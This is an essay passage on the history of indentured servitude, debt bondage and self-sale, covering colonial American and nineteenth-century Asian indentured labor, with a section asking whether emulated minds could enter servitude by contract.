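# Indentured servitude, debt bondage and self-sale, and whether copied minds could enter servitude by contract

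## Contracts, debts and sales that lead to unfree labor

Unfree labor is work that a person cannot lawfully or safely leave, whether or not they first agreed to it. Most enslaved people and serfs were captured or born into their condition, but many other workers entered unfree labor by agreement. They signed a contract to serve in exchange for a ship's passage, took a cash advance from an employer, pledged a child's labor against a loan, or sold themselves to a richer household when food ran out. Historians, judges and economists disagree about how much that agreement should count.

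The phrase "voluntary slavery" looks like a contradiction to a modern reader. Spicksley (2024), in *Voluntary Slavery and the Meaning of Slavery*, traces that reaction to abolitionists, who from the eighteenth century onward developed the model of slavery as an involuntary status that turns a person into a thing. Before then, on Spicksley's account, being someone's property did not have to mean being held involuntarily or reduced to a thing, so choosing to become property seemed less strange. As "voluntary slavery" came to sound absurd, people overlooked the exploitation of those who had submitted by agreement.

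### Entry, conduct and exit

The word "voluntary" blurs three separate matters. Entry is how a person came to be in the arrangement, conduct is who controls the work and by what means, and exit is whether the worker can quit and what they lose by quitting. Steinfeld and Engerman (1997), in *Labor – Free or Coerced?*, draw nearly the same distinction and point out that labor can be coerced in one dimension without being coerced in the others.

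English wage workers in the early nineteenth century freely chose an employer and agreed to a wage, but if they quit before the agreed term ended, a court could imprison them repeatedly until they went back. In mid-nineteenth-century Russia, the authorities treated nominally free workers who left a factory without permission as criminals, much like runaway serfs.

Working conditions and pay are a poor guide to whether a worker is free. Some slaves worked under a task system that left them part of the day to themselves, and Steinfeld and Engerman report the argument that slaves in the past often had higher incomes than free wage laborers. Cicero, the Roman statesman, described a hired man's wages as payment for slavery. During working hours, an overseer's control over a slave can look like a foreman's control over a hired hand, but the differences become clearer when the worker tries to leave.

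### Indenture, debt and self-sale

Most unfree labor that began with consent came from one of four arrangements. An indenture is a contract to serve for a fixed term, usually in return for passage and keep. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges their own labor, or a dependant's, as security for a loan, and the lender holds the worker until someone repays it. Debt peonage is debt bondage in which an employer keeps workers from leaving through advances they cannot repay. In self-sale, a free person agrees to become another's slave or dependant in return for a price, support or protection.

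| Form | What the worker gives up | For how long | Can the holder pass it on? | Do children inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indenture | Labor for a stated term | A fixed term, often several years | Often, by selling the contract | Not as a rule |
| Debt bondage | Labor as security for a loan | Until someone repays the loan | If the lender can transfer the debt | If heirs owe the debt |
| Debt peonage | Labor against an employer's advances | As long as a balance remains | If another employer can take over the debt | If heirs owe the debt |
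| Self-sale | Personal status, in whole or in part | For life, for a term or until redemption | If the buyer acquires a right to sell | Depends on the status acquired |

Local law and custom could change almost any cell, and the conditional entries show which rules to check. A creditor's hold on a worker lasts as long as the debt and passes with it, so the rules on assigning and inheriting debts determine whether a loan binds one person for a season or a family for generations. An indenture ends on a set date, but a debt ends when it is paid, and an employer who sets both the wage and the charges against it has some power to delay repayment.

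Self-sale differs from the other three because it can change a person's legal standing as well as their obligations. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, distinguished owning someone's labor from owning their body, and defenders of slavery later borrowed the distinction. Self-sale and slavery are not always for life. Stanziani's *Bondage*, a history of labor in Russia and Eurasia, describes people held under the Russian institution of *kholopstvo* as limited-term slaves.

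The main routes into unfree labor that involve no agreement are capture, birth and punishment. Raiders and armies took captives, slave and serf parents passed their status to their children, and courts sentenced convicts to labor. Conquerors could also impose service on a whole population. In Spanish America, as Steinfeld and Engerman recount, settlers briefly enslaved Indigenous people, then used the *encomienda* and *repartimiento*, two systems for extracting work or tribute from Indigenous communities, and later debt peonage. Throughout, estate owners wanted labor from people who already lived nearby, and advances of money eventually replaced some of the force used to get it.

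Members of the same family may also enter unfree labor by different routes. If a parent enters by agreement and a child by birth, an arrangement that began with consent can, a generation later, include only people who never consented. Steinfeld and Engerman note that slavery and serfdom formally began through agreements in some places and periods, though New World slavery never did.

### Where free labor ends

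Steinfeld and Engerman reject the usual list of free and unfree types of labor, and the idea that the line between the two is natural. Historians have usually classed wage labor as free, and apprenticeship, indenture, contract labor, peonage, serfdom and slavery as unfree. The usual test is whether an employer can compel work by physical force or legal penalty.

English wage workers, supposedly the model of free labor, went to jail for quitting. From the 1860s, American employers brought in contract laborers and paid their passage, but in the northern states these laborers could quit without any criminal penalty. Without criminal penalties to rely on, employers made a group of workers jointly liable for the debt of anyone who absconded, or had a property owner in the worker's home town guarantee the passage money. By the standards of twentieth-century American constitutional law, the English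 wage workers were unfree and the American contract laborers were free.

Economic conditions do not explain the difference. A common theory predicts legal compulsion where labor is scarce and land is cheap, because workers there can leave most easily. Labor was scarcer and land cheaper in the United States, yet it was England that jailed its wage workers. Steinfeld and Engerman conclude that explaining why employers in a given place had some means of compelling workers and lacked others requires looking at politics, courts and social norms.

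Steinfeld and Engerman's second argument is that compulsion normally means having to choose between unpleasant alternatives. A slave works to avoid torture or death, and a wage worker may work to avoid hunger. Both can be described as coerced, or both as choosing the lesser evil. Steinfeld and Engerman draw on the legal scholar Robert Hale to answer the objection that hunger comes from nature while prison comes from the state. A person without money goes hungry in a settled country because property law forbids them to eat food or farm land that others own. On this view, market pressure is also a product of law.

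Legal punishment is not always a harsher threat than lost pay. In nearly all American states in the first half of the nineteenth century, a worker who quit before the end of the contract forfeited any wages the employer had not yet paid. Losing months of back pay could hurt more than two weeks in jail, and English workers sometimes said they would rather serve a short sentence than miss a better-paid job. Steinfeld and Engerman grant that slavery normally involves far more coercion than wage work, but they argue that the difference is one of degree and that any sharp dividing line is arbitrary.

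Stanziani's *Bondage* reaches a similar view from Russian history. It argues that wage work in most Western countries long resembled domestic service, with many limits on changing jobs, and that free contracts gave workers real rights only between 1870 and 1914, and even then only a minority. It attributes the clear-cut opposition between free and unfree labor to both liberal and Marxist historians.

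The United States Supreme Court is the best-known defender of a sharp line between free and unfree labor. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), a peonage case, Justice David Brewer reasoned that whether peonage began voluntarily or involuntarily makes no difference to the character of the servitude. A debtor who had gladly agreed to work off a loan was still a peon if the creditor could force the work. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson explained that workers need to be able to leave because the right to change employers is their general defence against bad pay and harsh treatment.

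Steinfeld and Engerman are right that the idea of choice cannot by itself settle where the line between free and unfree labor goes. Jackson's reason still holds, because it concerns what the right to leave does for a worker, whatever one calls the worker's original decision. Steinfeld and Engerman come close to conceding this when they observe that a worker facing prison has very few options, while a worker facing only economic pressure has at least potentially many more. How many more depends on the worker's outside option, meaning the best alternative open to someone who refuses or leaves. A legal right to quit does little for a worker where there is no other employer, no land and no relief. So in any given case, it matters both what happens to people who leave and where they could go.

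### Minds that could be copied

Both facts would be unusual for a worker who exists as software. An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the economics of such minds, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how one could be made. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state in response to one another. They would then take apart a real brain, record each unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the language the program is written in but not how it works.

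A technician could copy an emulated brain by reading out its state and writing it into new hardware, leaving two identical minds that would diverge as their experiences differed. Raising a human worker takes about two decades of food, housing and schooling, and the next worker costs as much again. A copy of a trained lawyer would already have the training. The scan and the training would be one-time costs, and each further copy would need only a computer, power and upkeep. Someone would still have to pay for the computer, and Hanson suggests that a copy might start life owing the price of its own hardware.

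Hanson assumed that emulations would come before human-level AI, because designing a mind from scratch might prove harder than copying one. Progress in AI since 1994 has made that order look much less likely, and so emulations also look much less likely to earn good wages. Hanson's argument about copying and debt does not depend on when emulations arrive.

Nobody has emulated a human brain or anything near it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from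 the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

Brain emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a computer model that combines the two. Researchers have complete connectomes for a tiny worm and the adult fruit fly. For mice and humans, the largest densely mapped samples are each about one cubic millimeter. The human sample contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and human checkers have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

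In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but had not released the new part of its work, the link between brain and body. The published part rested on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and others, which gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that when the researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some held and some failed.

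In September, a new connectome of the male fly set off a wave of online videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available source code lacked a complete loop from sensing to movement, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

Forecasts for human brain emulation run to decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates three to eight years for fly and zebrafish emulations and "likely a few decades" for a human one. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 survey, so this estimate is not independent of it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the survey's project lead, suggests the late 2040s for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.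 In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

Schons estimates that running a human-scale model today, with neurons in their simplest form, would take about 20,000 graphics processors (the chips that also run AI models), and it would still run slowly. The cheap copies in Hanson's scenario therefore assume that hardware becomes far cheaper; at present prices, no worker's wage could cover the cost of running one. Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. Such a model would have no original who could sign a contract on its behalf. Schons regards emulating particular people as a further and even more speculative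 step.

If that step succeeds and the hardware becomes cheap, would emulated people be likely to enter servitude by contract, debt or sale, as so many biological people have? The answer depends on conditions that can be studied in the history of unfree labor: how lenders priced future work, what recruits knew when they agreed, whether the wages paid could reduce a debt, who punished those who left, and what else recruits could have done. Copying adds a difficulty, because a person may agree to the terms before the mind that has to live under them exists. The closest historical parallel is a parent whose self-sale also bound children not yet born.

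## How an indenture paid for a passage to America

More than half of the Europeans who migrated to the American colonies between the 1640s and the Revolution came as indentured servants, according to *Slavery and servitude* (2012), an introduction to the work of the economic historian David Galenson. A migrant signed a contract promising several years of labor to a merchant, who paid for the voyage and sold the contract to a planter in the colony. Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, describes indenture as a credit system for leasing human labor. Thousands of the contracts survive, so historians can check how the parties priced a person's future work.

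### From signing to freedom

In the early eighteenth century, an eighteen-year-old man with no trade could get from London to Virginia by making his mark on a contract. It bound him to serve a merchant, or anyone to whom the merchant transferred the contract, for a set number of years in a named colony. In return he got his passage, his keep during the term and a payment at the end known as freedom dues. The standard form also had him declare that he was single. A court kept a record of the agreement to protect recruits from kidnapping and merchants from false accusations of it.

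The merchant fed and lodged the servant until a ship sailed. Ships that had carried sugar or tobacco to England had room to fill on the way back, and servants were a useful cargo. When the ship arrived, the merchant's agent sold the servant's contract to a planter or farmer.

In 1981 Galenson knew of records from only two auctions of newly arrived English servants in the whole colonial period. Traders sold 68 servants from the *Tristam and Jeane* in Virginia in late 1636 or 1637, and 56 from the *Abraham* in Barbados in January 1637. The most common price at both was 500 pounds of tobacco, for men and women alike. Two free passengers on the *Tristam and Jeane* had each paid 450 pounds of tobacco for the same voyage, so the most common price was 11 percent above their fare.

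A planter could sell the unexpired part of the contract at any time. Price Genealogy's *Immigrant Servants Database* quotes a witness to the sale of one woman's contract in Accomack County, Virginia, recorded in March 1667. The seller told the buyer that she was sound apart from a boil on her arm, that she could wash and milk, and that she had hoed 15,000 tobacco hills. The price was two cows, two calves and 1,000 pounds of tobacco.

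Until his term ended, a servant lived in his master's household and was not allowed to marry. If he ran away, a court would usually lengthen his term. At the end of his term he collected freedom dues, which colonial law fixed at the same level for every servant in a colony. The Macmillan textbook chapter *A Servant Labor System* gives the usual amount in the seventeenth-century Chesapeake as a few barrels of corn and a suit of clothes. A servant who left early lost the dues, so Galenson compares them to a pension that a worker forfeits by quitting.

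### Why lenders wanted years of labor

The fare was £6 until the middle of the seventeenth century and usually £5 after that. An unskilled man in full-time work earned an estimated £10 to £15 a year, based on 1620 wage records for eight English towns (Galenson, 1984, *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas*). The fare was therefore about half a year's gross pay for a grown man, who also had to live on that pay. Teenage farm servants presumably earned less.

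A young laborer who had not saved the fare would have to borrow it, but he had nothing to pledge except his work, and once he landed he would be an ocean away from his creditor. English farm servants normally hired themselves out for a year at a time, which was too short to repay the fare. The lender needed a claim on several years of labor, in a place where somebody could supervise it.

People seldom used servitude to secure other kinds of loan, and Galenson thinks this is because lenders who dealt with neighbors could recover their money cheaply. In one exception, in 1640, the Barbados planter Richard Atkinson borrowed 2,000 pounds of cotton from John Batt and agreed that if he missed the repayment date, Batt could take "the body of me Richard Atkinson" as a servant for six years.

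The Virginia Company, which ran the colony in its early years, shipped workers to Virginia and in 1619 both rented them to planters and sold their contracts outright. The rentals do not appear to have continued. Galenson attributes this to Virginia's high death rate and poor communications, which meant that when a rented servant died or escaped, the Company could not tell whether the planter had been negligent. Selling the contract put the loss on the planter, who had more control over whether the servant survived and stayed.

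### How merchants set the term

Every servant had to repay about the same sum, because the fare was the same for everyone and upkeep and freedom dues varied little. Merchants adjusted the length of service, so more productive workers, who could repay the sum sooner, signed for fewer years.

The term T is the number of years at which the discounted value of the servant's yearly output, less keep, equals the passage plus the merchant's other costs. Discounting means counting a pound due next year as worth less than a pound today. If A is the expected yearly output less keep, C is the total cost and r is the yearly discount rate, then T solves this equation:

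A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ᵀ = C

Galenson sets C at £10, the top of his £5 to £10 range for the cost of delivering a servant, and r at 10 percent. His estimates from eighteenth-century London contracts give our eighteen-year-old a term of about 5.3 years, so A must be £2.52 for the equation to balance. The first year's £2.52 is worth £2.29 on the day the planter buys the contract, the second year's is worth £2.08 and the third year's £1.89. After five years the discounted total is £9.55, and just under a third of a sixth year brings it to £10.

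Galenson knew the term and worked backward to A, so this calculation illustrates the rule but doesn't test it. The prices of partly served contracts offer a rough check. By the same calculation, four years of work at £2.71 a year by an unskilled man who had signed at twenty would be worth about £8.60. Maryland probate appraisers of 1704–57 valued 28 male servants with four years left to serve at an average of £8.95. The sample is small, and Maryland's currency lost value against sterling over those years, so the close match may be partly luck.

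The equation can be rearranged to give the term directly:

T = ln[A / (A − rC)] / ln(1 + r)

The term depends heavily on A, the servant's yearly net output. If A were half as large, £1.26, he would have to serve about sixteen and a half years, more than three times as long. At £1 a year or less, no term would be long enough, because interest on £10 at 10 percent would absorb everything he produced. If the whole cost of his passage were £5 instead of £10, he would be free in about two years and four months.

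Expected deaths also lengthen the term, because the survivors have to cover the loss on those who die. If planters came to expect one more servant in ten to die in each year of service, and nothing else changed, the term would double to more than ten and a half years. Expected escapes lengthen the term in the same way.

An indenture fixed the length of service in advance. If the servant turned out to be weak or the price of tobacco fell, the planter bore the loss and could not add it to what the servant owed. The servant could not benefit from a good year either. Galenson notes that, unlike many debt contracts for service, an indenture did not end automatically if the worker repaid the principal.

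### What the surviving contracts show

Galenson tested the rule on two collections of contracts that English courts had recorded. The Middlesex collection covers 812 people who signed in 1683–84, and the London one covers 3,187 who signed in 1718–59. He analyzed only servants under 21, because four years was the standard term for adults and the records often omit other parts of an adult's bargain. This left 171 usable contracts from Middlesex and 2,049 from London. He used regression, which estimates how much one trait changes the length of the term when the other recorded traits are held constant.

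| Trait | Middlesex, 1683–84 | London, 1718–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 rather than 20 | 26 months longer | 26 months longer |
| Had a skilled trade | 9 months shorter | About 4 months shorter |
| Could sign their name | 7 months shorter | 1 month shorter |
| Woman rather than man | 18 months shorter | 2 months shorter |

Age had the largest effect on the length of a servant's term, and the effect is nearly identical in collections made decades apart. Literacy shortened terms less as it became more common. Of the Middlesex servants, 35 percent could sign, compared with 67 percent of the London ones. Women's advantage in getting shorter terms also shrank, which Galenson links to the growing number of women in the colonies. In the London contracts it had disappeared by the age of eighteen. A skilled trade shortened terms most for the youngest servants, and a skilled fifteen-year-old received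 a term 21 percent shorter than an unskilled one.

Under the rule, adults with valuable skills should have served less than four years, but they almost never did. Terms below four years make up about 1 percent of the London contracts and a smaller share of the Middlesex ones. Employers paid cash wages instead. Among the London minors, those who signed at twenty with a skilled trade received on average about £3 a year, while those without a trade received nothing. In 1759 James Corss, a 22-year-old accountant who had signed to work on a plantation in Antigua, complained that four years was too long, and his employer gave him a certificate excusing him from the last year. Galenson could not establish why planters preferred paying wages to shortening terms, though he suggests they may have wanted to recover the cost of hiring and training.

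The recorded traits account for slightly more than half of the variation in terms in each collection. Some of the rest must reflect traits that merchants could see but clerks did not write down, such as health and strength. Abramitzky and Braggion (2006), in *Migration and Human Capital*, studied how these unrecorded traits differed by destination. They estimated a switching regression on 2,066 contracts from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. This model allows a different rule for the length of service at each destination and lets unrecorded traits affect both the destination and the term. They estimated that servants who went to the mainland colonies were better than their recorded traits suggested, and that those who went to the West Indies were worse. The result depends on the statistical model, since nobody can now observe the unrecorded traits.

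Migrants had good reason to prefer the mainland. In 1675 the government of Barbados told the king that it could get few English servants, "having noe Lands to give them at the end of their tyme". Planters there had to offer better contracts. In the London collection, servants heading for Antigua served about five months less than similar servants heading for Pennsylvania, and those heading for Jamaica about three months less. Higher death rates in the islands should by themselves have lengthened terms, so Galenson infers that a servant's labor was worth more there. Terms for the West Indies were also shorter when sugar prices had been high the year before, with a difference of about five months between the lowest and highest prices of the period.

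### German migrants and the two-week limit

From the 1720s, many German-speaking migrants to Pennsylvania used a different contract. These migrants, called redemptioners, boarded on credit and owed the shipper a fixed sum. They had a short time after landing, two weeks according to Galenson, to find the money, often from relatives or friends. Those who could not pay had to enter service for long enough to raise the fare. Once they had a master, they had the same legal position as English servants.

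English indentures and redemptioner contracts divided the risk differently. An English indenture fixed the length of service before the voyage, and the merchant bore the risk that it would sell for a low price. A redemptioner owed a fixed debt but negotiated the length of service after landing, so a migrant who arrived sick, or when money was scarce, had to offer more years. However, redemptioners could choose their master and sign with him directly.

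Shippers charged extra for waiting to be paid. John Dick, a merchant, said in 1750 that they customarily added about 15 percent to the fare, while *Sailing Souls*, a history of the trade, puts the addition at 20 percent. In *Redemptioner Immigration to Pennsylvania*, the economist Farley Grubb (1986) estimated a return close to Dick's figure and compared it with the losses from default and death that it had to cover. Shippers could easily lose this return. In *The Phasing-Out of 18th-Century Patterns of German Migration to the United States*, Grabbe reconstructs the accounts of the *Devotion*, which took on redemptioners in 1802 because it had no other freight. Negotiating the servants' contracts in Philadelphia took from early October to 10 December, while the ship lay in port at its owner's expense. Brokers had forecast a good profit, but the voyage lost $2,600.

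Migrants who could not pay were in a weak position to bargain. Mittelberger reported in *Gottlieb Mittelberger's Journey to Pennsylvania in the Year 1750* that they had to stay on the ship until somebody bought them, and that the sick fared worst. Shippers also restricted where migrants could look for a buyer, which gave buyers an opportunity to exploit them. In *The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804*, Grubb (1988) analyzed 4,455 German and British contracts and found that, on average, servants received as much for their work as free laborers in the area. Their pay varied with productivity, working conditions and restrictions in the contract. Grubb concluded that competition among buyers had overcome the limits on migrants' search for a buyer.

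This is the best evidence that competition worked, although the comparison with free labor is inexact. Free workers' yearly earnings had to be estimated from daily wages and a guess about how many days they worked, and the available estimates for artisans disagreed so much that Grubb reported two. Servants had also given up the right to leave and given their masters the right to inflict moderate corporal punishment. If servants and free workers received equal pay, servants got little or nothing extra for accepting these conditions, unless secure employment made up for them.

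Families could share the debt, though in the Philadelphia records only husbands and wives signed joint contracts. Among Germans who landed in the city in 1785–1804, just over half of the single men entered service, compared with 35 percent of married adults and 40 percent of children travelling with their parents. Laws also covered the debts of relatives who died at sea. Under a Maryland statute of 1817, summarized in an index held by the Maryland State Archives, children were not liable for their parents' passage, and spouses were not liable for each other's if one had died. The statute suggests that some shippers had been charging the survivors.

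### How far competition protected servants

*The Market for Indentured Immigrants* (Grubb 1985) presents evidence that recruiters in English ports competed for good workers. It treats indentures as forward contracts, which fix today the terms of something to be delivered later, and compares them with the prices that servants fetched at auction in Philadelphia in 1745–73. If recruiters had been able to sign strong workers on the same terms as weak ones, the strong ones would have sold for predictably higher prices. Most of the expected price differences were absent, because recruiters had already given better workers shorter terms.

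Merchants do not seem to have made large profits on servants. Macmillan reports that planters paid about twice the cost of transport, but Galenson's figures leave much less room for profit than that suggests, because merchants also had to find recruits, feed them before the voyage and bear the loss when servants died at sea. The historian Gloria Main found that servants' living conditions in seventeenth-century Maryland were typically no worse than those of many small planters.

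Competition for recruits took place before they had a master. A recruit who signed in London agreed to serve whoever later bought the contract. A cruel planter paid the same price at auction as a decent one, and his servants' terms were no shorter. Henry Smith of Accomack County, whom a colonial court judged to be "one of the most wicked of men", severely abused his servants, according to Price Genealogy. Competition at the port could make all servants' terms reflect the average risk of being sold to a master like Smith, if recruits knew about that risk, but it could not compensate the people he bought for his abuse.

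A free worker could have left Smith, but servants had no right to leave and depended for protection on colonial courts and the statutes regulating their treatment. The introduction to Teaching American History's *The Necessariness of Servitude Proved* observes that Virginia's settlements were so spread out that conditions varied widely, whatever the protective laws said. Some laws favored the master. According to Macmillan, a woman who gave birth during her term usually had to serve two extra years and pay a fine. Galenson writes that the extra time repaid the master for work she had missed, and that a father who could not pay for the child's upbringing could also have to serve longer.

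Many servants never had a negotiated contract. Jensen (1955), in *Indentured Servants*, notes that written indentures were only the best-known form of colonial servitude. Galenson's collections therefore describe the people whose bargains went before an English court, who may well have been better informed than other servants.

Shorter terms or cash might have persuaded recruits to risk going to early Virginia if they knew how many newcomers died there. If they did not know, competition gave merchants no reason to compensate them for the risk. Either way, the pricing rule counts mortality only as a cost to the lender. A planter who expected to lose servants wanted more years from each one, so mortality made terms longer. Because he owned only a few years of a servant's labor, he also lost nothing if overwork shortened the servant's life after that.

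There is good evidence that competition limited what merchants could take from servants at signing. Competition protected servants much less during the term, when they could not leave and their treatment depended on the master who had bought them.

### Why Europeans stopped using indentures

In Maryland in 1674–79, planters' estates still held almost four servants for every slave. Over the following decades, planters in the Chesapeake, South Carolina and the West Indies replaced most of their servants with enslaved Africans. Galenson (1981), in *White servitude and the growth of black slavery in colonial America*, describes two steps. Planters first bought slaves for unskilled field work and kept importing servants as craftsmen and managers. Later they trained enslaved workers in the skilled jobs too, and bought fewer servants of any kind. He attributes the timing of each step to changes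 in the cost of servants relative to slaves, which moved separately for unskilled and skilled labor.

Part of the change came from rising real wages in England between the 1680s and the middle of the eighteenth century. Recruits had better options at home, so merchants had to offer shorter terms to attract them, and the same £10 bought a planter fewer years of work. Enslaved workers, by contrast, served for life, as did their children.

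Slavery does not explain the end of indenture in Pennsylvania, where redemptioners remained common. More than 40 percent of the Germans who entered Philadelphia in the early nineteenth century went into service to pay for the voyage, according to *German Immigrant Servant Contracts* (1994), a published register. The trade then collapsed, and Grabbe dates the last indenture in the city to 9 December 1820.

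Galenson attributes the end of European indenture to the falling cost of the voyage relative to migrants' wealth. He assumes that people strongly preferred to save for the fare, because servants gave up the freedom to marry, trade and choose where to live. As European incomes rose and fares fell, more people could afford to do so. Fares from Britain to the United States fell sharply in the early nineteenth century, mostly by about 1830, well before steamships took over the passenger trade. On the route from northern Germany, Grabbe found fares of up to $100 around 1800 and $30 in 1848.

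Grubb (1994), in *The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United States*, tested the competing explanations on evidence from the system's last sixty years and rejected falling fares, weak demand and legal restrictions as causes of its end. He concluded that better ways of financing migration had replaced servitude, and that chance events determined when it ended. Grabbe's own figures support Grubb on the timing, since fares fell significantly only after 1820, when the trade was already over. Lower fares better explain why it never came back. By the 1830s the debt that had once taken years to work off was far smaller, and many more families could avoid it.

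The financial panic of 1819 may have been one of the chance events. It left few employers willing or able to buy years of labor in advance. Lenders were also discovering how weak their security was. Under Pennsylvania law, redemptioners who refused to sign an indenture on arrival were merely debtors, and the creditor had to sue them. Private investors had paid the passage of 385 migrants from Württemberg, who landed in Philadelphia in 1819 and refused to sign. The investors lost $4,000 and were ruined. Caribbean sugar planters revived indenture in the middle of the century, using workers from Asia.

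## What Asian indentured workers were told and what they agreed to

Sugar planters in the British Caribbean could no longer compel their former slaves to work after 1 August 1838, when the transitional system of compulsory "apprenticeship" ended. In Barbados they kept wages low by restricting emigration, which left freed people with few other employers. In several other colonies planters gave up sugar, and many looked overseas for workers. India became their main source of labor. Planters and officials called the Indian and Chinese laborers they recruited "coolies", a word that is now offensive.

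Long contracts also protected planters at harvest time. Persaud (2019), in *Escaping Local Risk by Entering Indentureship*, suggests that because growers have only a short period in which to cut cane, free workers could demand higher pay or leave for another estate, which workers bound for several years could not do.

British governments approved indentured labor at a time when economists influenced by Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill prized individual liberty. In *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, Hui and Kambhampati examine how supporters justified the system and how unequal information and bargaining power limited recruits' freedom.

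Slavery was still legal in Cuba, but British pressure was cutting off the supply of enslaved Africans. Hu-DeHart's *Chinese Coolie Labor in Cuba in the Nineteenth Century* describes how planters first tried to attract free Europeans, who did not want to work in a slave society, and in 1844 sent an agent to China. Slave imports fell from 30,473 in 1859 to 145 in 1865. In 1867, 14,263 Chinese workers landed, the most in any year. Ng's *The Chinese Commission to Cuba (1874)* quotes an 1853 estimate by Humphrey Marshall, a Kentucky planter and American envoy to China, that a Chinese worker cost $80 a year, far less than a slave.

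According to *Asian Indentured Labor in the 19th and Early 20th Century*, more than 2.2 million people, including Africans and Pacific Islanders, worked under long written contracts in the colonial plantation world between the mid-1830s and the early 1920s. Roughly half were Indian. The figures below for Indians come from Persaud, and those for Chinese workers come from Hu-DeHart.

| Destination | Workers from | Years | Number |
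|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | India | 1834–1900 | 453,063 |
| British Guiana | India | 1838–1916 | 238,909 |
| Natal (South Africa) | India | 1860–1911 | 152,184 |
| Trinidad | India | 1845–1916 | 143,939 |
| Cuba | China | 1847–74 | 124,813 |
| Peru | China | 1847–74 | About 95,000 |
| Fiji | India | 1879–1916 | 60,965 |
| Jamaica | India | 1845–1915 | 36,412 |
| Suriname | India | 1873–1916 | 34,304 |
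| All Indian destinations | India | 1834–1916 | 1,195,278 |

Ng gives higher figures for Chinese workers, more than 140,000 for Cuba and 120,000 for Peru, partly because these cover everyone who embarked, including those who died at sea.

### From an Indian village to a sugar estate

A farm laborer in Basti, a north Indian district that sent workers abroad every year between 1873 and 1916, who agreed to go to Fiji would first have met a recruiter. Recruiters had to renew their licenses every year, could work only in particular districts, and earned a fee for each person they enrolled. In some years more than a thousand held licenses. Many also illegally used unlicensed subcontractors.

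The recruiter had to bring the recruit before a magistrate or another registering officer, who was supposed to check that the recruit understood the terms and had agreed to them freely. The recruit then went to a depot at Calcutta to wait for a ship. An emigration pass recorded his name, father's name, caste, age and home.

A recruit could still change destination at the depot. Bechu, a Bengali who could read and spoke several languages, had signed up for Trinidad, but when he reached Calcutta no ship was ready to go there. The recruiter offered him British Guiana instead, and he eventually agreed. Bechu later campaigned against the planters and testified to a royal commission. He complained that planters stretched the working day beyond what the contract allowed, though they insisted that they had kept to it. He did not accuse the recruiter of deceiving him.

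The contract usually ran for five years. The worker paid nothing for the voyage out and received a fixed wage, housing, medical care and some benefits at the end of the contract. In Fiji, Jamaica and Suriname, a man's wage was one shilling a day from 1873 to 1916. Natal paid only ten shillings a month but supplied all his food. The other three colonies supplied food for a limited time and deducted its cost from his pay, at prices set by the government. Persaud cites evidence that these prices were inflated, so a recruit who compared wages could easily misjudge which offer was better.

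London merchants had offered more productive servants shorter contracts, but under the Indian system every man going to the same colony signed on the same terms. Changing the terms required legislation in both India and the colony, and private contracts were illegal, so recruits could only accept or refuse the offer. Persaud calls this a government-run monopsony, a market with one buyer. The only other legal way to go was to pay for the voyage, and just 0.7 percent of the Indians who went to Fiji did so.

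When the ship landed, officials assigned the man from Basti to an estate. He could not easily move to another, and officials allowed transfers mostly to reunite families. Leaving the estate without permission was a crime.

After five years an indentured worker could work for someone else. But in Fiji, Trinidad and several other colonies he usually had to stay for ten years before the government would pay for his voyage home, and in the meantime he might sign a second indenture. Some colonies also made life after indenture harder. Fiji limited Indians' right to own land. Natal charged Indians who had finished their indentures a tax of £3 a year, when an indentured worker there earned £6 a year. They could avoid the tax by signing again or going back to India.

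### The eight-year contract in Cuba

A few Spanish firms controlled the trade in Chinese workers to Cuba. They depended on Chinese brokers to find recruits, and on the Portuguese authorities in Macao, who allowed the ships to leave after Britain barred its own subjects from the trade. Recruits waited for a ship in "barracoons", the word slave traders used for their holding pens in Africa.

Before the men embarked, someone was supposed to read the contract to each of them in his own dialect. It was printed in Spanish and Chinese, and the worker kept a copy. The Spanish heading was "Chinese Emigration to Cuba", while Hu-DeHart translates the Chinese one as "Labour Employment Contract". Cubans called the workers *colonos asiáticos*, Asian colonists, but the Chinese heading didn't suggest that the men were going as settlers.

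The worker owed eight years of service for four pesos a month, plus food, housing, medical care, two sets of clothes and a blanket each year. Days he missed through illness did not count toward the eight years. He started in debt because the agent advanced him between 8 and 14 pesos, which his employer took back at one peso a month. In an 1858 contract summarized by the Early Americas Digital Archive, the advance was eight pesos for passage and provisions, plus six for clothing.

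At that rate he would repay 14 pesos in fourteen months and still have almost seven years to serve, so his length of service did not depend on how much he owed. The planter got the worker's labor for all eight years because he had bought the contract from the shipping firm.

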